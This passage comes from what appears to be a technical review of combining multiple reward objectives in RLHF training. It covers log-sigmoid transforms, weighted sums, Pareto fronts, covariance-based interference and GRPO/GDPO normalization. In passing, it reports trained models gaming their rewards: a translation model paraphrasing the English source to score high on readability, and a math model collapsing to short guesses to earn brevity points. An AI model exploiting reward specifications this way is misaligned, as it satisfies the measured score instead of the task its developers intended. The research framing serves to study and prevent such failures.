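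The measure suits the log-sigmoid rule because it counts responses that do well on both objectives, which that rule is designed to favor and the raw sum is not. A developer who accepts a loss on one objective in return for a larger gain on the other would need a different test. The judge was separate from the scorers used in training, but it learned from the same preference data, so it may make some of the same errors.

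Neither part of the rule helped alone. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made results worse. Wang and colleagues tested this only on helpfulness.

The rule also requires choosing a reference for each objective. The canned refusals and the 85th percentile described earlier were the references for single objectives. For the combination, Wang and colleagues used the median of the starting model's scores in best-of-k, and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for PPO. Lowering an objective's reference makes its reward flatten sooner, which shifts optimization toward the other objective, so the references control much of the balance that weights control in a sum.

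### Later tests

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several transformations of a single reward. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of overall preferences, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

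| Reward during training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score divided by its running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centered score | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centered score | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid rule avoided the collapse of the raw score, but the trained model was slightly worse than its starting model when comparisons were adjusted for length. Without that adjustment, it won 53.8% of comparisons. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should be bounded, but the log-sigmoid has only an upper bound.

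Their preferred reward, the sigmoid of the centered score, is the probability of beating the reference. They did not combine objectives. If a developer added these probabilities across objectives, the sum would be the expected number of objectives on which a response beats its reference, and a high score on one objective would again compensate for a low score on another, though less strongly. The two responses from the example would score 1.80 and 1.44.

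Flattening high scores can also slow training. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on video generation, found that an uncentered sigmoid gave nearly the same reward to every video in a group, so training stalled, while raw scores worked. The scorers judged single videos rather than pairs.

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues tested a similar idea on the Anthropic data and measured each objective separately. They doubled harmlessness scores below zero, replaced each score r above zero with log(1 + r), and added the unchanged helpfulness score. Against a model trained on the unweighted sum of the raw scores, the model trained on this reward won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that did not end in a tie, and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. Counting ties as half a win lowers the harmlessness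 figure to 61%.

This is stronger evidence than a joint measure would give that a nonlinear rule can improve one objective without hurting the other. However, doubling the negative scores also gives harmlessness more weight, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on a sum that weights harmlessness more heavily. Zero is also an arbitrary threshold for Bradley-Terry scores.

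Nonlinear rules filter out lopsided responses. *FACES* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, ranked existing candidate responses by five scores, without training a model. Of the quarter with the highest arithmetic mean, 2.4% were critical failures, while the top quarters under the geometric mean and two other nonlinear rules contained none. The geometric mean's top quarter had slightly lower average scores for support strategy and for outcome.

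Training can fail even when the rule requires success on both objectives. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for a response under 200 tokens. The results below are for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 11.8% |
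| Equally weighted sum | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9% | 20.5% |
| Correctness, with a bonus for brevity only if correct | 58.1% | 33.2% |

Under both sums and the minimum, the model ended up writing only a guess, about nine tokens long. Compensation can explain this for the equally weighted sum, because a guess always earns the brevity point, while a long solution earns the correctness point only some of the time. It cannot explain the result for the minimum, under which a wrong guess earns nothing. The minimum rewards only responses that are both correct and short, yet the last rule produced more of them. Training on the minimum therefore failed to maximize its reward, and the fault lies in the training process.

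The log-sigmoid rule would not have helped here. Li, Woo and colleagues used GRPO, which standardizes rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt. A reward with two possible values still has two after the log-sigmoid transformation. If both rewards use the same reference, the transformed values add up to the equally weighted sum on a different scale, and GRPO's standardization removes that difference. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) likewise found interference under a range of combination methods, including nonlinear ones.

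The later results support a narrower claim than the 2024 experiment might suggest. Limiting the reward for responses that already score high often helps when the scorer is imperfect, but the log-sigmoid is not consistently the best way to do this, and no rule guarantees that training will find the responses it ranks highest.

### Which trade-offs can weights reach?

A common objection to weighted sums is that no choice of weights can reach some compromises. *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on designing molecules with language models, rejects the arithmetic mean for this reason and uses rules such as the geometric mean instead. The argument concerns the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. If the front bends inward, a weighted sum always selects one of its ends.

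Suppose three responses score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights sum to one, the better of the first two always has a combined score of at least 5, and the third always has 4. The third response therefore never scores highest, although neither of the others beats it on both objectives.

A language model, however, can give different responses to the same prompt. If it gives the first response half the time and the second response the other half, its average scores are (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. Mixing any two models in this way gives average scores on the straight line between theirs, so the achievable averages form a convex set, with no inward bends. Every point on the Pareto front of a convex set is optimal for some choice of weights.

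*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier proof of convexity to show that, in reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, weighted sums with positive weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy and no others, provided the learner may randomize. If the learner must always take the same action in the same state, weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies. The result also holds under a limit on the KL divergence, because a mixture of two models within the limit is also within it.

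Adjusting the weights can still be a poor way to control the trade-off between objectives. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every mixture of the two has the same combined score, and with any other weights the best policy always takes a single action. They prefer Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable average on each objective and can select each mixture.

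A KL penalty also removes the ties, because the penalized optimum is unique. If the reference model takes the two actions equally often and β is 0.1, increasing the weight on the first objective from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the second action's share from 50% to 65%. At β = 0.01, the same change raises it to 99.8%, so the jump returns when the penalty is weak.

Convexity applies to average scores, but each user sees only one response. A model with average scores of (5, 5) may give half its users a helpful but dangerous answer and the other half a safe but useless one. A developer who wants every response to be acceptable would prefer a model that scores (4, 4) on every response. The order of averaging over responses and combining objectives doesn't matter for a weighted sum, but it does for other rules, such as taking the minimum. Averaging first and then taking the minimum gives 5 for the mixture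 and 4 for the third response. If the developer instead takes the minimum for each response and then averages, the mixture scores 0 and the third response still scores 4.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) covers rules for combining objectives, from taking the weighted sum to using only the worst score, and applies them to each objective's average score. Such a rule can balance the objectives on average and still permit individual responses that do well on one objective and poorly on another. The log-sigmoid rule combines the scores for each response before averaging, so it can favor balanced responses.

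The usual objection does hold for a restricted class of models. A network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent every distribution over responses, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their outputs. Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, the optimal model for a weighted sum of rewards is not always a weighted average of the specialists' parameters. In their tests with three equally weighted objectives, multi-objective decoding achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than parameter averaging.

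## How can one objective hold back another during training?

Perfect training on a weighted sum sacrifices some of one quality only where doing so improves the sum. Actual training takes many small steps, during which one objective can slow or reverse progress on another. This can happen in at least four ways, only one of which requires a Bradley-Terry loss.

| Mechanism | What happens | Does it depend on Bradley-Terry? |
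|---|---|---|
| Opposed labels | Training favors the overall winner of a comparison, which is worse on one objective | No, any loss that favors the overall winner does this |
| Shared sigmoid | A large gap on one objective shrinks the training signal for the others | Yes, though similar losses that flatten out also do it |
| Negative covariance | Responses with a high combined reward tend to score low on one objective | No |
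| Group normalization | Rescaling the summed reward for each prompt removes differences in size | No |

### Opposed labels

Suppose image a scores 3 points higher than image b on matching its text prompt, but image b scores 1 point higher on beauty. If both scores have a weight of one, image a's total is 2 points higher, so under the Bradley-Terry model 88% of raters prefer it. DPO then makes image a more likely relative to image b, which makes the model's images for this prompt less beautiful. Jang, Kim and colleagues call this a reward conflict and regard it as a fundamental limitation of DPO's Bradley-Terry model (*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, 2025).

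However, the additive model is designed to make this trade-off. If a developer gives both objectives a weight of one, 3 points of prompt matching outweigh 1 point of beauty, so training should favor a. If the developer wanted beauty to count four times as much, the total gap would be 3 − 4 = −1, and a label favoring a would teach the wrong trade-off. A label that opposes one objective is therefore an error only if the overall judgments do not reflect the weights the developer wants.

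An objective can still improve on average when some labels oppose it. Suppose the gaps on the two objectives are independent and follow the same bell curve. The objectives then rank the images in opposite order in half of all pairs, but the image with the higher total is the more beautiful one in 75% of pairs. In the other 25%, the beauty gap is always the smaller of the two. Training on the overall labels will therefore tend to make images more beautiful, though more slowly than training on beauty alone.

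Jang and colleagues used four existing models to score the images in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between images. The correlation between the human choices and the beauty scores was 0.01. A correlation this close to zero means that the choices carry almost no information about beauty, not that they oppose it, although Jang and colleagues present it as evidence of conflict. If raters had given beauty substantial weight, and beauty were unrelated to the other qualities they cared about, the correlation would have been clearly positive. A developer who wants beautiful images may well find these labels inadequate, but the remedy is a separate source of information about beauty, such as a beauty scorer.

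A simple way to avoid opposed labels is to keep only the pairs in which one response wins on every objective. Jang and colleagues report that this discards 82% of the training data. The remaining pairs also contain no information about how to weigh the objectives against each other, because the objectives never conflict in those pairs.

### Recording wins and losses

Jang and colleagues propose multi-reward conditional DPO (MCDPO), which keeps the opposed pairs. For each pair, they record whether the first image wins (+1), loses (−1) or ties (0) on each objective. The image model receives this list as an input alongside the text prompt.

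In the example, the list is (+1, −1). Training makes a more likely than b when the input is "win" on prompt matching and "lose" on beauty, and makes b more likely than a when the two labels are swapped. The model can therefore learn from the same pair that a matches the prompt better and that b is more beautiful.

In the formula for the total gap, each objective's gap is multiplied by its entry in the list, written γ_k:

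conditional gap = w₁γ₁ × (gap on objective 1) + … + w_Kγ_K × (gap on objective K)

Each entry has the same sign as its gap, so no term is negative. The conditional gap in the example is 3 + 1 = 4.

The experiments used five objectives: the human choice and the results from the four scorers. Jang and colleagues divided each scorer's range into 100 bins and counted two images as tied if they fell in the same bin. They wrote the list of outcomes in words, such as "win tie", and passed it through the model's text encoder. They first trained only the newly added layers to use this input, then trained the whole model. To generate an image, the user sets each objective to "win", or to "tie" to leave it out. The sampling procedure also steers the image away from what the model would produce for "lose".

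According to the paper's derivation, a perfectly trained model has the reward w₁γ₁r₁ + … + w_Kγ_K r_K for each list. Asking for a win on everything sets every γ to +1, which gives the ordinary weighted sum. In the example, a then leads b by 3 − 1 = 2, as before. MCDPO changes how the model learns about beauty, but it does not remove the trade-off between beauty and prompt matching.

The derivation also needs more information than the labels contain. Whenever the input is "win" and "lose", the favored image is by construction the one that wins on prompt matching and loses on beauty. The labels for each list are therefore unanimous, and any positive weights would fit them. As with unanimous raters, the gaps can keep growing during training, so the model's final weights may depend on the network and how long it trains.

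### One sigmoid for all objectives

The Bradley-Terry loss for an overall label is −log σ(G), where G is the weighted sum of the gaps in favor of the chosen response. Its derivative with respect to the gap on objective k is

−w_k × σ(−G)

The factor σ(−G) is the probability the model gives to the response the rater rejected. It depends only on the total, so it is the same for every objective. If each objective had its own label and loss, the factor would be σ(−g_k), which depends only on that objective's gap. The table compares the two factors for weights of one.

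| Gaps on the two objectives | Shared factor | Separate factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 and 0.5 |
| 5 and −3 | 0.12 | 0.0067 and 0.95 |

In the second row, the second objective gets about 1/75 of the training signal that its own loss would give it. This makes sense if the goal is to predict the overall label, because the model already assigns 99.3% probability to the rater's choice and can learn little more from the pair, and the label doesn't indicate whether the second objective contributed to the choice. The weak signal is a problem if the developer wants the model to learn both objectives well.

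Pairs that tie on the easy objective still give the other objective a full training signal. Suppose 1 pair in 20 is such a tie, and the rest have a gap of 5 on the easy objective. The average factor for an objective whose gap is still zero is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.0067 = 0.031, compared with 0.5 under its own loss, so it learns about 16 times as slowly. With enough varied data and training, it can still catch up. The shared sigmoid does lasting harm when training ends early or when the easy objective has a large gap on nearly every pair.

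*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* compares interference to gradient starvation, in which one dominant feature leaves a neural network little signal for learning others. In the paper's tests, spectral decoupling, a known remedy for gradient starvation, made the language model collapse at every strength tested, even when accuracy was the only objective. Those tests used reinforcement learning, so they do not show whether the remedy would work for DPO.

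Reinforcement learning on separately trained scorers has no shared sigmoid. Each scorer's loss used a sigmoid, but only on the gap for its own objective. When the language model then trains on the sum, the update is

w₁ × (update for objective 1) + … + w_K × (update for objective K)

and a high helpfulness score does not reduce the credit for an extra point of harmlessness. The log-sigmoid rule also avoids the problem, because each objective has its own sigmoid and a high score flattens only that objective's reward. A reward model that trains on the weighted total of its outputs, as *ReWorld* does, has the shared factor in that part of its loss.

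MCDPO makes the interference from the shared sigmoid worse. For gaps of 5 and −3, ordinary DPO has a total of 2 and a factor of 0.12. MCDPO reverses the sign of the second gap, so the total is 8 and the factor is 0.0003. Jang and colleagues therefore drop objectives at random during training by setting their entries to "tie". The probability is 15% for prompt matching, 20% for each of the other three scorers and zero for the human choice. If the first objective is dropped, the total falls to 3 and the factor rises to 0.047, about 140 times as large. Without dropping, the trained model beat the original more often on beauty (96.0% of the time, compared with 91.8% with dropping) but less often on prompt matching (49.2% compared with 57.6%). This is what one would expect if beauty had been holding back the harder objective.

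### Negative covariance

Even without a shared sigmoid, training on a sum can lower one of its parts. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference* derives a rule for when this happens. Take one small training step that maximizes the combined reward R minus a KL penalty, with the current model as the reference. Writing η for the step size, which plays the role of 1/β, the optimum has the same form as before:

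new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(ηR(y)) / average of exp(ηR)

The new average score on objective k is therefore

average of r_k × exp(ηR) / average of exp(ηR)

where both averages are over responses from the old model. For a small step, exp(ηR) is approximately 1 + ηR. Substituting this and dropping terms in η² gives

change in the average of r_k ≈ η × (average of r_k R − average of r_k × average of R)

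The expression in brackets is the covariance of r_k and R. An objective rises if responses with a high combined reward tend to score high on it, and falls if they tend to score low. With many prompts, we compute the covariance within each prompt and then average, so the arbitrary constants that Bradley-Terry scorers add for each prompt have no effect.

For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

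Cov(r_k, R) = w_k × Var(r_k) + sum over the other objectives j of w_j × Cov(r_k, r_j)

The first part is never negative, so an objective can fall only if its scores are negatively correlated with those of at least one other objective. Suppose two objectives have weights of one half, standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, and a correlation of −0.4. Their covariance is −0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.4.

| | Raw scores | Scores divided by their standard deviations |
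|---|---|---|
| First objective with R | ½ × (0.25 − 0.4) = −0.075 | ½ × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 |
| Second objective with R | ½ × (4 − 0.4) = 1.8 | ½ × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 |

With raw scores, the first objective falls while the second rises, but with standardized scores both rise. The responses, the chosen weights and the correlation are the same in both columns, so the mismatch of scale alone causes the interference. The developer could also prevent it by making the first weight more than 1.6 times the second, because 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.4.

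If two objectives are standardized and equally weighted, neither can have a negative covariance with their average, because each covariance is half of one plus their correlation. With three objectives, a covariance can be negative. For example, if the first objective has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two, its covariance with the equally weighted average is (1 − 0.6 − 0.6)/3 = −0.07. This could happen if a developer combines one helpfulness scorer with two similar safety scorers.

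A negative covariance means that an objective will fall, but it doesn't necessarily mean that training has gone wrong. If the second objective really matters four times as much for a typical difference, the fall in the first is a trade-off the developer has accepted. The developer never chose that trade-off if the scales differ only because raters were noisier on one objective or because one scorer trained for longer.

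### When an objective rises and then falls

The covariance depends on which responses the model currently writes, so its sign can change during training. In this invented example, the model at first mostly writes rambling non-answers, which score 0 on both helpfulness and brevity. Full answers score 1 on helpfulness and 0 on brevity, and one-line answers score 0.3 on helpfulness and 1 on brevity. With weights of one, the combined rewards are 0, 1 and 1.3. The first column is the sum of the step sizes so far.

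| Total step size | Non-answers | Full answers | One-line answers | Average helpfulness | Covariance of helpfulness with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 13% | 48% | 39% | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 33% | 67% | 0.53 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0% | 13% | 87% | 0.39 | −0.02 |

At first, full and one-line answers both replace non-answers, so helpfulness rises. Once the non-answers are nearly gone, one-line answers replace full ones and helpfulness falls. The rewards and weights stay fixed throughout, so whether the objectives appear to conflict depends on when training stops. At a total step size of 3, both objectives have improved, but by 10, helpfulness has fallen by a third from its level at 3.

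Small steps of this kind lead to the optimum with a KL penalty relative to the starting model. The third row, for instance, is the optimum for β = 1/6. Perfect training on this sum under a weak penalty therefore produces the same decline in helpfulness.

The last row also shows why a covariance close to zero is not necessarily reassuring. The covariance shrinks as the model settles on one kind of response, even if that response is bad on the objective in question. In the paper's example with two responses, the covariance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the worse one. It is largest when p is one half and zero when the model always writes the worse response.

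The rule assumes that a training step can change each response's probability independently. In a real network, raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. PPO and GRPO also clip each update to limit how much it can change the model. The paper proves that an objective with a positive margin of improvement still doesn't fall if clipping removes less of the update than that margin.

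The paper also turns the rule into a training method called COVER, which tracks a running average of the covariance between each objective's reward and the weight that the update gives to each response. When this average falls below a target, COVER raises the objective's weight for the next step. It never lowers an objective's weight directly, although raising one reduces the others' shares of the total. Raising an objective's weight can't help when all responses to a prompt score the same on that objective, because the covariance is then zero whatever the objective's weight.

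### Normalizing the summed reward

Group normalization can affect any kind of reward, though most experiments on it use simple rules, such as one point for a correct answer. With several objectives, GRPO takes each response's total reward, subtracts the group's average total, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely.

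Suppose there are two objectives, each worth one point, and two responses with totals of 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so subtracting the average from each total and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, because the average rises to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.41. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that a response that succeeds on both objectives should be reinforced more strongly than one that succeeds on only one.

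For a single prompt, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every advantage by the same positive number, so it can't change which objectives rise, but it does change how much each prompt counts. When the model gets every answer to a prompt wrong, for example, only the brevity reward varies, and normalization scales that variation to a standard deviation of one. The one-quarter weight on brevity then has no effect, because it shrinks the deviations and their standard deviation by the same factor.

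Normalizing the sum also preserves any difference in scale between the rewards. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for large groups, a reward's correlation with the advantage is its covariance with the sum, divided by the product of their standard deviations. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, these correlations are −0.16 for the first objective and 0.97 for the second. Normalizing each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.55.

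Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more within groups. With the summed reward, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it paraphrased the English sentence in English. The paraphrase contained no difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. With each reward normalized separately, the accuracy score was 0.66, the readability score 0.69 and the win rate 68.8%.

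The summed reward also lowered accuracy for the other two models, but the trained models still beat their starting points, with win rates of 66.0% and 53.0%. Separate normalization raised the win rates to 76.8% and 88.8%. This is fairly direct evidence that mismatched scales can cause interference, because the two methods differ only in whether they normalize the rewards before or after adding them.

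### Normalizing each reward first

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, also normalizes each reward within the group before adding the results. It then normalizes the summed advantages across the whole training batch, so that they don't grow as the developer adds objectives. Before this second normalization, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41.

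Another of the paper's examples does not work. Suppose three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one objective and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. GDPO does the same when the objectives have equal weights, because their normalized values are opposites and cancel when added, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages.

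GDPO did better than GRPO in most of the experiments. In the first, language models learned to call software tools and received one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its output had the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so the gain could come from correcting this difference in range as well as from preserving the distinction between totals.

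The second experiment rewarded the model for answering mathematics problems correctly and for keeping responses to at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
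| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Every model exceeded the length limit less often on all five mathematics benchmarks when trained with GDPO than with GRPO. The smallest model was also more accurate with GDPO on all five benchmarks, but the two larger models were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. All three models were less accurate on AIME after training than before, so GDPO reduced the accuracy lost by training for shorter responses but did not eliminate that loss.

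In a third experiment, on programming with three rewards, the two methods' pass rates differed by no more than one percentage point on every benchmark. GDPO's programs had fewer bugs, and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

Separate normalization has its own drawback. Suppose that 15 of 16 responses stay within the length limit and that 8 of the 16 are correct. The one long response gets a length advantage of −3.75 because length failures are rare in this group. If it is correct, its correctness advantage is 0.97, for a total of −2.78. A wrong answer within the limit gets 0.25 − 0.97 = −0.72. Training therefore penalizes the correct long answer nearly four times as heavily as the wrong short one, although each earned one point.

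In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) report much worse results for GDPO. They trained two models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length, and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B-Base | Within the length limit | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B-Base | Within the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| Add, then normalize (GRPO) | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
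| Normalize, then add | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

GDPO left both models far less accurate than they were before training. Separate normalization can't be the whole cause, because the method in the third row also uses it and its accuracy is close to GRPO's. That method lacks GDPO's normalization across the batch, but Liu and colleagues found that omitting it occasionally caused training to fail. Jiang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

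DVAO, the method the paper proposes, weights each normalized reward by its standard deviation in the group. The standard deviations then cancel, leaving the ordinary weighted sum minus its average, over a divisor that is larger than GRPO's unless the rewards are perfectly correlated. Prompts on which the objectives conflict therefore have less effect on training. Like GRPO, DVAO gives totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. GDPO preserves this distinction, but DVAO had the best accuracy of the multi-reward methods, so the distinction can't have been essential in this experiment.

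Changing the reward may matter more than changing the normalization. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with either GRPO or GDPO quickly learned to keep responses short, while correctness fell at first. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference with either method. When they instead gave the length point only to correct answers, the early drop in correctness was much smaller. With GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B then scored 57.7% on AIME, compared with 53.1% under the original length reward and 55.4% before this training. But the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

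## What do experiments show about interference between objectives?

Objectives interfere even in experiments that don't use Bradley-Terry scores. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, which also derived the covariance rule, is the broadest study. It tests nine established ways of combining objectives on six datasets, using language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Five combine the rewards, as the equally weighted sum does, and four combine the gradients, which are the changes that training would make for each objective alone.

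An appendix to the paper defines the rewards, which all lie between 0 and 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a response gets one point for a correct answer, one for clarity (a marked answer and visible steps) and one for conciseness (fewer tokens than the average training response so far). On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the helpfulness reward rises with the number of words, up to 150. Only the harmlessness reward, used on PKU-SafeRLHF, comes from a trained network, an existing toxicity classifier. The paper avoids learned preference models because their errors would add noise. No reward is therefore a Bradley-Terry score, and no Bradley-Terry loss links the objectives. The results show how objectives can interfere without Bradley-Terry scores, but not whether such scores would make the interference worse.

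### The same rewards on different models

The paper defines interference as one objective improving while another falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range and by more than the usual noise between evaluations. The 30 runs on MATH-500 covered three small models and ten methods, including the paper's own, COVER. Interference occurred in 19 of the runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell each time.

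Eighteen of the 19 runs that showed interference used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model from the same family, only the equally weighted sum caused interference, and eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives. These are single runs, and the test set has only 100 problems, so the exact counts could easily change. But the difference between 18 of 20 runs on Qwen2.5 and 1 of 10 on Qwen3 is too large to dismiss as noise. The pattern was the same with GRPO, where 20 or 21 of 30 runs showed interference (the paper gives both counts), only one of them on Qwen3.

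The objectives also interfered in larger models. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, while it rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base. These models all trained on the same kinds of reward, so adding rewards cannot by itself explain why some lost accuracy and others gained it.

The paper offers a theoretical explanation for the difference. Let V be the average combined reward and V* its best possible value. If there is a positive constant μ such that

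½ × (squared length of the gradient of V) ≥ μ × (V* − V)

then the gradient can vanish only at the best value, so training cannot stall earlier. The paper's formula gives a larger μ when the model already assigns a high probability to the best response, and when the gradients from that response's tokens reinforce one another. A model with a small μ might get stuck writing short, clear and wrong answers. But the paper does not measure μ for any model, because the quantities it depends on are too expensive to compute. It is therefore still a conjecture that Qwen3 has a larger μ than Qwen2.5.

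### Training on accuracy alone

Accuracy might fall late in training even without other objectives, because reinforcement learning can be unstable. To check this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each MATH-500 reward separately, with three random seeds.

| Rewards in training | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
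| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

With training on accuracy alone, accuracy also fell after its peak, but by less than half as much. Most of the fall therefore comes from combining the objectives.

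Conciseness is the most likely cause of the interference. Training on accuracy alone raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89 without any reward for it, so those two objectives hardly interfere with each other. Training on the combined reward made responses less than a quarter as long as training on accuracy alone did. The definition of conciseness makes this worse, because a response has to be shorter than the average so far. That average falls as responses get shorter, so responses must keep getting shorter to count as concise. Training on accuracy and clarity without conciseness would test this explanation.

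It is also doubtful that the training failed. Compared with accuracy training, the combined reward lowered accuracy by 0.18 but raised clarity by 0.10 and conciseness by 0.37. The gain in conciseness is approximate, because conciseness is measured relative to each run's own average length. Even so, the equally weighted sum of the three rewards rose. A developer who dislikes this result has reason to question the weights or the definition of conciseness before questioning the decision to add the rewards.

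### What covariance predicts and misses

According to the covariance rule, an objective falls if responses with a high combined reward tend to score low on it. On IFEval, the rule correctly indicated which objective would fall. The covariance of helpfulness with the combined reward was close to zero on average and negative for 42% of prompts, and helpfulness fell by 0.04 (standard deviation 0.03 across seeds). Instruction following had a much larger covariance and improved by 0.19.

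The results on other datasets are less tidy. The table shows single runs with equal weights, and the covariances are multiplied by 100.

| Dataset and objective | Average covariance | Prompts with negative covariance | Score at start | Score at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), accuracy | 1.44 | 0% | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −0.01 | 29% | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| MBPP (programming), tests passed | 0.81 | 0% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
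| XSum (news summaries), coverage | 0.04 | 2% | 0.24 | 0.05 |

On MBPP and XSum, the main objective fell even though its covariance was positive on average and rarely negative for individual prompts. MATH-500 accuracy also fell from its peak with almost no negative covariances. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness rose even though its average covariance was slightly negative. This mismatch is milder because the average includes a long plateau, where covariances are small anyway.

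The paper attributes the missed declines to the fact that the rule describes only one training step. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the covariance is positive at every step, the rule predicts a rise at every step and therefore an overall rise. A more likely reason is the rule's assumption that training can change each response's probability independently. Suppose every program that the model writes for a hard problem fails its tests. The covariance for passing tests is then zero on that problem, and the update rewards only brevity. The network may then also write shorter programs for problems that it used to solve. In the MBPP run, programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens, but the paper does not test this explanation.

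Gradient direction also failed as a warning sign. Researchers often say that two objectives conflict when their gradients point in opposite directions, but on the three small models where the paper measured this, the gradients were mostly neutral or slightly aligned throughout training, even when accuracy was falling.

### Raising the weight of a falling objective

COVER increases an objective's weight when its recent covariance is below a target. The researchers tried several targets for accuracy on MATH-500, again with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and three seeds.

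| Covariance target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no COVER | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 0.352 | 0.158 | 0.968 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

The covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, and targets in that range did not help. It never reached the targets of 0.20 and above, so in those runs COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. The results show that more weight on accuracy protects accuracy but reduces conciseness somewhat. They do not show that covariance is a good signal for when to add the weight, which would require COVER to beat a schedule that raises the weight by the same amounts regardless of the covariance.

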